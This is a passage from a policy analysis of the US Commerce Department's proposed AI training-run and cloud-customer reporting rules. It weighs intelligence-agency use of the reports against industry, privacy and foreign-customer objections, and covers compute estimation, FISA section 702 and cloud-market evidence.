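A laboratory might decide whether to accept reporting by comparing the benefit with the expected loss. Let *B* be the value to the laboratory of using American chips instead of its next-best option, *q* the laboratory's estimate of the chance that somebody will reuse its report in a way that harms it, and *L* the loss if that happens. The laboratory accepts reporting when *B* is greater than *q* × *L*. With invented figures of $20 million for *B* and $100 million for *L*, it accepts only while *q* is below 0.2.

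Suppose that, without a firewall, the laboratory estimates *q*, the chance of harmful reuse, at 0.3. Its expected loss is $30 million, so it refuses. The government then builds a firewall that cuts the true chance to 0.05. If the laboratory believes this, its expected loss falls to $5 million and it accepts. If it has seen no proof, it may keep using 0.3 and refuse, because its decision depends on its own estimate of *q*.

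The laboratory can accept without being certain that the firewall works as described. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that it does, the result is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.2, which is the break-even point. Above 40%, accepting is the better choice.

Even with a trusted firewall, the laboratory may refuse if *L* is large or *B* is small. If a leak would cost it $500 million, it accepts only while *q* is below 0.04, so a chance of 0.05 is still too high. If *L* is $100 million but a foreign cloud offers nearly the same service, *B* might fall to $5 million. The limit would then be 0.05, the same as the chance of a leak under the trusted firewall.

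Repeated reporting adds to the risk. If each quarterly report carried an independent 2% chance of harmful reuse, the chance of at least one harmful reuse over twelve reports would be about 21.5%. A laboratory that valued three years of access at $20 million would refuse, even though each report looked fairly safe.

Real companies may not calculate this way, and they may disagree about what counts as harm. A laboratory breaking export controls would count a lawful penalty as part of *L*, but the government has no reason to protect it from that penalty. Designers of a firewall therefore have to decide whether it blocks enforcement use as well as intelligence use.

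### What American organisations told BIS

The comments on the 2024 proposals come closer to the view that government should collect less. Most objectors still accepted some collection but disagreed about how much.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade body for web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, wanted BIS to withdraw the proposed cloud rule. Its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argued that the government had no good evidence that checking identities would reduce cyberattacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also doubted that the checks would deter criminals, who can lie about who they are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) favoured a workable version of the exemption from identity checks for providers with good programmes against abuse.

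Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advised BIS to start with customer identification and postpone the reports on AI training until allied countries had adopted matching rules. They warned that both well-intentioned and malicious developers might otherwise move to clouds outside the United States. They also asked BIS to explain more clearly which risk the AI reports were meant to address.

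**Burden.** Commerce had estimated that one customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. i2Coalition compared this with a survey of global banks, in which a review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Banks have different duties and often have complicated corporate clients, so the comparison probably overstates the cost for a cloud company. But a provider would also have to check its American customers, since it could not otherwise know which customers were foreign.

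BIS estimated that its proposal for developers would require 5,000 hours of work a year, which is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) said its members expected the work to take considerably longer and asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports in its October comment on the same proposal. Annual reports would reduce the paperwork, but a training run of several months could begin and end between two of them.

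**Thresholds.** The cloud proposal left its technical conditions to be set later, and i2Coalition complained that providers would have to treat any AI work by a foreign customer as reportable in the meantime. Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended a compute threshold that BIS could adjust. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, which Omaar wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that the compute thresholds in the developers' proposal could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. SIIA asked for a common way of counting operations, since different methods can give different totals for the same run.

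A better threshold would address many of these complaints without a firewall between safety and intelligence uses. The threshold also affects how many people reuse could harm, because a vague definition puts more customers' details in the government's files.

Industry groups worried that the collected information could leak. SIIA objected to sending sensitive reports by email, even as encrypted attachments with the password in a separate message, because anyone who got into the inbox could have both. It wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated system with strict access controls. The Chamber asked for secure storage and an exemption from Freedom of Information Act requests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) warned that foreign adversaries could target the customer data that providers would have to gather under the cloud proposal.

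A legal firewall that keeps the NSA from reading a report offers little protection against a foreign spy who breaks into the Commerce Department. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to collect shorter reports and delete them sooner, whatever one thinks of American intelligence agencies.

The fullest legal objection on surveillance grounds is in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024), which argued that the cloud reports would force many providers to break the Stored Communications Act. That law generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before compelling a company that offers storage or processing to the public to hand over customer records. The January proposal would have required providers to report the same names, payment details and access records routinely. The group argued that the president's general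 emergency powers cannot override this specific statute, and it asked BIS to drop the reporting duty or limit it to companies outside the act.

The group took up an argument Robert Litt and Richard Salgado had made a few days earlier. Litt had been the top lawyer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so the objection did not come only from people who distrust security agencies.

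The Center for Democracy & Technology also worried that providers might keep the identity documents of journalists and dissidents. CCIA feared that other governments would copy the rule to find such people, or would demand the data from American companies and their foreign resellers. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) called the identity checks a threat to free speech online.

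### How often intelligence use comes up

Four of the letters show how small a part intelligence use played in these objections.

| Organisation and proposal | Burden | Thresholds or definitions | Breach | Surveillance | Intelligence use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Democracy & Technology, cloud | Possible loss of foreign customers | Definition could cover almost any large model | Providers become targets for hackers | Disclosure without legal process | Mentioned once, as a lawful way to obtain records |
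| CCIA, cloud | Costs could end free security services | Rule reaches purely American transactions | Foreign adversaries could target the data | Foreign governments could demand data | Not mentioned |
| SIIA, developers | Quarterly reports too frequent | Wants a common counting method | Email unsafe; wants isolated storage | Not raised | Not mentioned |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, developers | Wants annual reports | Asks when to report a cluster again | Wants secure storage | Not raised | Not mentioned |

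None of the four organisations objected to American intelligence agencies reading the reports. Only the Center for Democracy & Technology mentioned intelligence work. It noted that Congress already allows investigators to obtain the same customer details through legal process, such as a national security letter, which is an administrative demand for records in cases of terrorism or foreign spying.

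The commenters' silence about intelligence agencies doesn't mean they consented. BIS had not named an intelligence agency as a recipient, so they had no specific plan to oppose. A privacy group that demands a subpoena for every disclosure is also demanding one for disclosures to intelligence agencies, even if it doesn't name them. And the letters came from American organisations, while the laboratories with most to fear were abroad.

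A firewall would not have resolved most of the objections in the letters. It would not have shortened the quarterly reports, clarified vague definitions or satisfied the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure to safety officials as much as to intelligence officials. SIIA suggested limiting reports to what BIS needed for "national defense", a phrase that could easily cover intelligence use.

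### Calls for wider reporting

Two organisations wanted BIS to collect more from developers than it had proposed. One was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the institute, asked that companies disclose unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of finding them. If a model showed such an ability the day after a quarterly report, BIS would otherwise not learn of it for three months.

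He also wanted the raw results of red-team tests, because companies usually give an average, which can hide a rare but serious failure. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon 99 times out of 100, the average looks good, but officials need to see the one response in which it helped. Other recommendations included a confidential channel for employees, identity checks on large domestic cloud customers, and a national registry of large groups of advanced chips.

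Chaudhry thought data centres were well placed to notice the jumps in usage that might indicate a large training run. i2Coalition had told BIS that providers cannot monitor their customers' workloads. The two claims are partly compatible, because a provider can see how many chips a customer rents without knowing what software runs on them.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was more concerned with what happens after a report arrives. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that BIS use clear criteria for sharing safety-critical and security-critical information with other bodies. BIS could tag reports by issue and share them with specific recipients for a limited time. More ambitiously, it could become a clearing house that sorts reports before passing them on.

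These proposals address a weakness in the case for collecting less. Officials cannot act on a report they never receive, and a company may be the first to learn that its model is dangerous. But the proposals increase the damage a leak could do. Raw red-team data might include working instructions for an attack, and a chip registry would show a thief where the country's computing power is. In the illustration, wider reporting raises *L*, so a company would report willingly only at a lower *q*.

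Tagged sharing could be compatible with a firewall if the criteria named the permitted uses as well as the recipients. A testing body might receive a red-team result for 60 days to reproduce it, while an intelligence agency received nothing unless it showed a specific need. IAPS's recommendations leave open whether intelligence agencies would be recipients, so BIS would have had to decide that when it wrote the criteria.

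## What a report adds to what intelligence agencies already know

The benefit supporters expect from intelligence use and the harm critics fear both depend on how much of a report would be new to the agency. If the agency already knows about a training run, it gains little from the report, and the laboratory loses little more. Outsiders can't directly measure how much would be new, because agencies keep what they know secret. But outsiders can work out what an analyst would learn from each field of a report and whether another source would supply it.

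### What each field would tell an analyst

An analyst could learn a lot from the types of identifying details about foreign customers that BIS listed in the Federal Register (January 2024). The payment source could show that a ministry is funding a laboratory that calls itself private. IP addresses could show which city the engineers work in, unless they route their connections through somewhere else. An agency can also start surveillance from an email address or telephone number, and so learn far more than the report contains.

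American developers would also report the location of their work, according to the law firm Skadden's *US AI industry reporting for duty* (2024). A building that uses as much electricity as a small city is seldom secret, so the location is most useful when several companies share a site and outsiders don't know which one is training there.

Analysts can use the start and end dates to estimate when a new model will appear. Laboratories usually spend weeks or months refining and testing a model after the main run, so the end date gives a rough earliest date for release. If the provider later corrects that date, an analyst may suspect that machines failed or that the laboratory changed its plans, but can't tell which.

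Reports of planned runs would give the government more warning. A developer's notice due on 15 January would cover plans up to the end of June. If the company had already decided on a run starting on 1 April, it would first have to report it in that notice, two and a half months ahead. The same notice would give five and a half months' warning of a run starting on 30 June. Reports on foreign customers are due within 15 days of the transaction, so the warning they give depends on how early the customer books its chips.

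Only developers would report the results of danger tests, which reveal more about a model than any other field in the report. An analyst can only roughly infer what a model might do from the number of operations used to train it, but a test may show that the model has found an exploitable flaw in widely used software. BIS also wanted to know how companies train their models to respond to different kinds of input, as it explained in the Federal Register that September. An analyst could use these answers to judge what foreign models might soon be able to do.

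Details of security measures show how hard it would be to steal the weights. American officials could use them to help an American company close a gap in its security. The January draft leaves unclear whether the report would describe a foreign customer's own safeguards. If it does, an agency could use the description to plan a break-in. The agency would also learn from an entry about a past theft that somebody else may have a copy of the model.

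### Working out the size of a run

The remaining fields, chips and compute, allow a calculation:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP a second for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. They reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the developers' proposal, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

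Neither proposal lists utilisation as a field, so an analyst would have to assume it. At 30% utilisation the same run takes about 39 days, and at 50% about 23. The run time also depends on the number format, since an H100 works roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer would not avoid the threshold by changing format.

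An analyst can also run the calculation backwards to estimate the number of chips, which the cloud report leaves out. Suppose a provider reports a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s over 90 days. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the customer needs about 96,000 of them. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the range is about 77,000 to 129,000 chips, which is precise enough to rule out a university project.

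An analyst can also estimate the budget from the same fields. The 29-day run uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The analyst can be fairly sure that a customer spending that much is serious, whatever the model turns out to be.

### Why the size of a run says little about the model

A second formula, C ≈ 6ND, relates the size of a run to the model it trains. C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

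The analyst also needs a ratio between the two unknowns, because one equation can't determine both. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that, for a fixed amount of compute, using about 20 tokens per parameter produced the best model. With D = 20N, the formula becomes C ≈ 120N². At that ratio, a run of 10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens.

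Developers now often depart from that ratio. A smaller model costs less to run once it has customers, so a developer may "overtrain" it by using far more than 20 tokens per parameter. At 200 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP gives a model of about 0.29 trillion parameters trained on 58 trillion tokens. The analyst who assumed 20 would have overestimated the number of parameters threefold.

Many developers also build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula counts only the parameters in use, so it can leave out most of the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, said in a December 2024 technical report that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's main training. An analyst who knew only that total and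 the 2022 ratio would have guessed 166 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, each about a quarter of the true figure.

Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to infer what a model is like from the size of its training run. The model attempts problems and learns from graded answers, and developers can use a lot of compute to generate these attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. Two runs of equal size may therefore produce very different models, depending on how the developer divided the compute between generation and training.

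Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount halved every year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would achieve what took 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The analyst would need to know how good the laboratory's methods are, which neither BIS proposal covers directly. A laboratory can reduce the compute further by training its model on a better model's answers.

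In their advice to BIS, Feldgoise and Dohmen separated the question of what makes a model "large" from the question of whether it has abilities that could help a cyberattacker. The bureau would have to answer both, and the cloud report would help a lot with the first but hardly at all with the second. The Future of Life Institute similarly warned in *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements* that a quarterly snapshot from developers has "limited utility without additional context".

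The number of operations used in a training run is better evidence of a laboratory's resources than of its skill. It is more useful to an intelligence agency that already knows the laboratory's earlier models and methods.

### What other sources show

Laboratories publish some of this information themselves, as DeepSeek did. If a laboratory also releases a model's weights, an analyst can count the parameters and test the model's abilities directly, which is much better than estimating them from a FLOP total. But the weights appear only after training, and the laboratory chooses what else to disclose.

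Satellite images give earlier warning of new capacity than reports do. An analyst can watch a data centre for months as builders add cooling equipment and a substation, then estimate how many chips it will hold. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double that, 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. The estimate depends on the type of chip, and it gives only the site's maximum computing capacity. A full data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training one large model or answering millions of customers' questions.

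Chip-sales records list the buyer and the quantity sold. They are most useful when the buyer trains its own models. If the buyer is a cloud provider, the records do not show who rents the chips, and smuggling or resale can hide the user completely.

| Source | Who is training | Size of the run | When an agency learns of it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications and released weights | Usually clear | Sometimes published | After training | The laboratory decides what to publish |
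| Satellite and power data | Owner of the site, at best | Upper limit only | During construction | No sign of who rents the machines |
| Chip-sales records | First buyer | Upper limit only | At sale or delivery | Rental and resale hide the user |
| Surveillance under section 702 | The chosen target | If the target discusses it | Before, during or after training | Needs a target first |
| Report on a foreign customer | Customer and its owners | Estimated operations | Within 15 days of the transaction | Covers American clouds only |
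| Report by a developer | The company itself | Above the threshold, with details on request | Up to about five and a half months ahead | Covers only companies that US rules reach |

### Section 702 as another route

US agencies can also get information about foreign laboratories from cloud providers through section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write procedures for targeting non-Americans abroad, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves them for up to a year. The government can then order providers to help it collect a target's communications without court approval for each target. An ordinary cloud company would count as a provider, because the term includes companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024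 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025).

Intercepted communications can reveal much more than a report. Engineers' emails might describe the next run, the data, the budget and what went wrong last time. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) cites the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under section 702.

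In April 2024 Congress widened the list of companies that the government can order to help, adding any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or may do so. Places such as homes, hotels and restaurants are exempt. The change followed court decisions against the government. The law firm ZwillGen says the judges had apparently excluded businesses with access to the equipment but not directly to the communications passing through it. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance, cites a New York Times report that the case concerned data centres for cloud computing.

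For training runs, the extension matters most when the company that runs the building is separate from the cloud provider. BIS's January draft would have required only the provider to report. Under the wider definition, an agency might also be able to approach the building's operator.

The Senate Intelligence Committee said it expected a much narrower use. According to the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), Congress meant the new wording to cover only the type of company in the court case, and the government planned to seek help from an "extremely small" number of companies. The Justice Department promised Congress a classified list of those companies and was to report every six months on its use of the new definition. These commitments allow some oversight, but the statute's wording remains broader than the committee's explanation.

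Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force continue until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court had reportedly given its latest annual approval in March. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection under the existing orders will end on 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply until then, and according to KIOS they risk fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse.

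Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse of Section 702 had not caused a substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted an early renewal so that internet companies would not start refusing to cooperate. Supporters of renewal have considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, while privacy groups want a separate debate on requiring a warrant to search for Americans' data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that it was still undecided on 18 November whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

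If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a court order for each target after March. They will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that it is using or about to use the place or equipment they want to monitor. A report on a foreign customer could help show the second by identifying the customer's account. It would help show the first only if the ownership details pointed to a foreign government, because renting a large cluster doesn't make a company an agent of a foreign power.

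The lapse could also make the reports more attractive to intelligence agencies. Shortly before the lapse, two Senate committee chairmen urged the administration to look for other ways to collect intelligence on the targets it might lose. Compulsory reports would be one way to collect it on any target that rents American chips, and they would not require a court order.

Even with section 702 in force, an agency must choose a target before collecting anything, and the collection must fall within the scope the court has approved. The latest approval was still secret in June, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered a commercial AI laboratory with no known link to a foreign government. The law also concerns communications, which clearly include an engineer's email about a run, but it is less clear whether they include the training computation itself.

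### What only a report supplies

A report's main advantage over these sources is that it connects a customer with a run before anyone suspects the customer. An agency that already has a name can ask the provider for records through legal process, search its own files or begin surveillance, but without a name it doesn't know whom to ask about. The Commerce Department estimated in January 2024 that its cloud rule would affect a core group of about 25 American providers, and as many as 1,837 firms if every telecommunications reseller also resold cloud services. An agency could question 25 companies informally, though they would not have to answer. Finding one customer among the resellers would be much harder.

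The other main advantage of a report is that the agency could learn in advance who intends to begin a large run and when. Construction work shows only that somebody will soon have the capacity for one, and a release shows that somebody has already finished one. Intercepted messages might also reveal these plans, but only if the agency was watching the right people.

On these points, a very short report would be almost as useful to an agency as a long one. The customer's name, the existence of the run and its dates would be enough for the agency to start its own inquiries. Shortening the list of fields would therefore reduce what a thief could steal but do little to limit intelligence use.

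Intelligence agencies could learn more that is new to them from reports on American developers than from reports on foreign customers, although their proper role is to study foreign laboratories. US agencies may not use section 702 to target anyone inside the United States, so it would not give them an American laboratory's plans, defences and failed tests. The quarterly notices would give them that information.

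### Runs that would never appear

Both BIS proposals would miss many large runs abroad. A foreign government or company that trains on its own machines in its own country has no American provider to report it. Cloud companies outside the United States are beyond BIS's jurisdiction, as Feldgoise and Dohmen noted. The domestic proposal covered foreign branches of American companies but did not mention subsidiaries. The law firm Steptoe took this to mean that subsidiaries were not covered, in *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*.

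Some important runs would also be too small to require a report. DeepSeek's V3 needed about a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP by the estimate above, yet it was competitive with leading models of its time in the company's own tests. As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below the threshold unless officials lower it, but lowering it would cover more ordinary customers.

The projects that most interest intelligence agencies are probably the least likely to appear in the reports, because a military laboratory that wants secrecy has good reason to avoid computers under American jurisdiction. As an invented example, suppose that ten foreign projects are large enough to report and two of them are secret military ones. If half of the eight ordinary projects rent from American clouds but each military project has only a 10% chance of doing so, BIS can expect 4 reports on ordinary projects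 and 0.2 on military ones. Less than 5% of the expected reports would then cover military projects, which are 20% of the total.

Some laboratories that want to avoid notice would probably still appear in the reports. Export controls make the best chips hard to buy in some countries, so a laboratory there may have to either rent them or train a weaker model. It may also rent through a front company and assume that nobody will recognise the name. A report on one such laboratory could be more useful to an agency than many reports on ordinary businesses.

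The importance of the missing projects also depends on what the agency is trying to learn. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump asked for intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American competitiveness as well as security. Commercial laboratories with no military connection are relevant to competitiveness, and they are the foreign customers most likely to be in the files.

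## Whether intelligence use drives away foreign customers, laboratories and governments

BIS never finalized either of its 2024 proposals, so nobody has seen how foreigners respond to a training-run report that American intelligence agencies can read. The available evidence comes from other cases in which foreigners had reason to fear American surveillance or control.

A customer can refuse to cooperate by renting chips elsewhere. A laboratory can keep renting but withhold what it knows about its models. A government can steer its companies towards other providers, decline to adopt a matching rule, or expel inspectors.

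### Cloud sales after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about PRISM, a programme through which the agency collected foreigners' communications from American internet companies under section 702. Many people in the industry expected foreign customers to leave American cloud providers. In the best-known forecast, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American providers could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in revenue by 2016, and 10 to 20% of the foreign market (ITIF 2013). The estimate relied partly on a survey in which 10% of foreign respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider.

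In *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, the research firm Forrester put the possible loss at up to $180 billion, assuming that customers worried more about spying than they valued the cloud.

European customers do not seem to have acted on that worry for long. European cloud providers' share of their regional market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about 15% since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have 70% of the market, which was worth €61 billion in 2024.

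These figures aren't a direct test of the forecasts, because they begin a year after the forecast period ended. American providers might also have grown faster without the disclosures. But if distrust had lasted, European rivals should have gained from it, and instead they lost almost half their market share. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, attributes the loss to scale. American providers invest about €10 billion a quarter in Europe, which no European company can match.

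A laboratory planning a large training run needs tens of thousands of linked chips, which few cloud providers can supply, so leaving its provider would hurt it more than it would hurt a retailer that stores invoices. The laboratory also has more to lose by staying, since an intelligence agency is far more likely to care about its plans than about the retailer's invoices. In the earlier illustration, *B*, *q* and *L* would therefore all be higher for the laboratory. This makes the Snowden case reasonable evidence about ordinary customers but weak evidence about the few that a training-run report would cover.

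### Europe's sovereign-cloud measures

European officials have reacted more strongly than European customers. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a regulation to reduce dependence on foreign providers. Its explanatory memorandum warns that foreign laws can compel a provider to hand over data and, separately, that a foreign government's decision can interrupt the service.

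The proposal would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. At the first level, a provider must keep and process data inside the EU. The third requires EU ownership and control, although the Commission can recognise providers from other countries. One condition for recognition is that the provider's home government cannot use control over the provider to obtain data unlawfully, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The fourth level rules out any foreign interference. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the stricter levels would be difficult for American companies to reach because of the US Cloud Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand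 data from American companies wherever they store it.

All this would probably not shift much business. The rules mainly concern public bodies, and the Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need the fourth level. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the design is more likely to preserve the status quo. The EU has not yet adopted the regulation and aims to do so in late 2027. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) records support from several European organisations and complaints of discrimination that come mostly from outside the EU.

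The Commission has already applied similar criteria to its own purchases. Raconteur's *EU restricts US cloud services plan* describes a six-year, €180 million contract that the Commission awarded to four groups of European providers. The contract is worth about €30 million a year, or roughly 0.05% of the European cloud market in 2024.

European laws on data storage would not stop an American provider from filing a training-run report, since the provider knows who rents its chips even if encryption hides the customer's data. But BIS's January draft did not count foreign subsidiaries of American providers as US providers. Unless officials treated such a subsidiary as a reseller, a French laboratory might have avoided the report by signing with one, without giving up American technology or an American brand.

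### Where Chinese companies train

American agencies would most like to read about Chinese laboratories, many of which already train abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China would get about 24% of its computing power from data centres in other countries by the end of the year. It expected the share to reach 31% by the end of 2027, but warned that the figure is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely name their customers. Three-quarters of the foreign centres China uses are in South-East Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026).

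Chinese companies train models in places such as Malaysia, then answer users' questions on machines in China, a practice they call "train abroad, infer at home". 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese report from August 2026, explains that a gap in American export controls for remotely rented chips made this mostly lawful. A company broke the law if it rented restricted machines without a licence while on an American blacklist, hid its real owner behind a shell company, or smuggled the chips home.

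Because renting offshore is lawful, it is hard to infer a company's motive for doing it. A Chinese company might have chosen a Malaysian data centre because American agencies would find it harder to watch, or because it was cheaper or had room. The company would respond differently to a reporting rule depending on its motive.

| Why a customer avoids an American provider | What it does instead | Whether a firewall against intelligence use would win it back |
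|---|---|---|
| Fear of surveillance | Rents from a non-American provider, perhaps one with American chips | Yes, if the customer believes in the firewall |
| Fear of being cut off | Looks for chips that Washington does not control | No |
| Price or shortage of capacity | Goes wherever machines are cheap and available | No |
| Fear of penalties | Hides its identity or stays away | Only if the firewall also blocks enforcement use |

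Fear of penalties grew in the summer of 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI had trained a model on a cluster of advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand to get round American export controls. He also accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed turning technology and trade into political tools. About two weeks after Kratsios made the accusations, foreign media reported that BIS had begun investigating Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

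If Kratsios was right about Thailand, American officials found out without a reporting rule where a Chinese laboratory had trained its model. They then used the information in a public accusation. Another Chinese laboratory would have good reason to expect the same treatment if an American provider reported its run.

In November, the United States moved to cut off much of Chinese companies' access to AI computing power abroad. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that data centres in third countries will need an American licence before they supply these companies with significant AI computing power. The rule takes effect 90 days after its official publication.

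Chinese companies have responded by turning to Chinese chips. Tencent is considering shifting up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. They expect the change to set them back because domestic chips are scarce and slower. Moonshot warned that losing access abroad could lengthen its major release cycles from six months to more than a year.

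For years the companies could have left American chips because of surveillance, but they left only when Washington restricted their access. This suggests that the fear of being cut off influenced them more than surveillance did. They may still have cared about surveillance, since renting from a Malaysian or Singaporean company let them use American chips without becoming an American company's customer.

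The November rule could provide a better test. Analysts quoted by The Straits Times noted that it still lets Chinese companies lease data centres inside the United States, where American agencies have the most legal power to watch them. If many Chinese laboratories now sign such leases, fear of surveillance cannot have been what kept them away. If few do, the reason will be less clear, because they may expect Congress or BIS to close that route too.

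### What foreign laboratories share with American testers

CAISI, the American testing body, has made its agreements with American companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) named Google, Microsoft and xAI as new partners, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. It listed no Chinese or European company. This may be as much because CAISI didn't ask foreign laboratories as because they refused, and no account has emerged of a Chinese laboratory turning down a request.

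A Chinese laboratory would have obvious reasons to refuse to work with CAISI, because any dangerous failure it reported would go to an office whose duties include assessing it as a competitor. When the Commerce Department set up CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to assess "adversary" AI systems and the state of international competition, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the department also expected the centre to work closely with the intelligence community.

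Foreign laboratories have promised some openness in other settings. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the French company Mistral, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish how they manage severe risks, and to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, including their "respective home governments". The wording suggests that companies found it easier to promise sensitive information to their own government than to a foreign one. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu to its export blacklist over alleged help to the Chinese military, which is unlikely to have encouraged the company to volunteer information to the Commerce Department.

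If a laboratory releases its model's weights, refusing to deal with CAISI withholds only information about what happened before the release. That information includes the plans and early warnings that a training-run report is meant to provide, which a laboratory that fears American agencies would be most reluctant to share.

### Allied governments and the British testing dispute

The comments on the 2024 proposals give little evidence of how foreign governments would have reacted. The letters discussed earlier all came from American organisations, and a foreign government might have complained privately to American diplomats instead of submitting a comment.

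A dispute in September 2026 shows more of how an ally behaves. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI, which left the companies to choose between disappointing the British tester and annoying the White House, according to enikos.gr's summary of a Politico report. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* dates the Politico report to 24 September. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account Business Standard carried in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

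An unnamed American official told Politico that the request followed existing policy for every new frontier model, because the developers were American. Anthropic seemed to have complied. It had not given UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. OpenAI declined to comment, but UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

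The British government responded mildly. A spokesperson said that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that Britain was working closely with Washington. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, had already acknowledged the missing Anthropic model in a letter to a parliamentary committee, and said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

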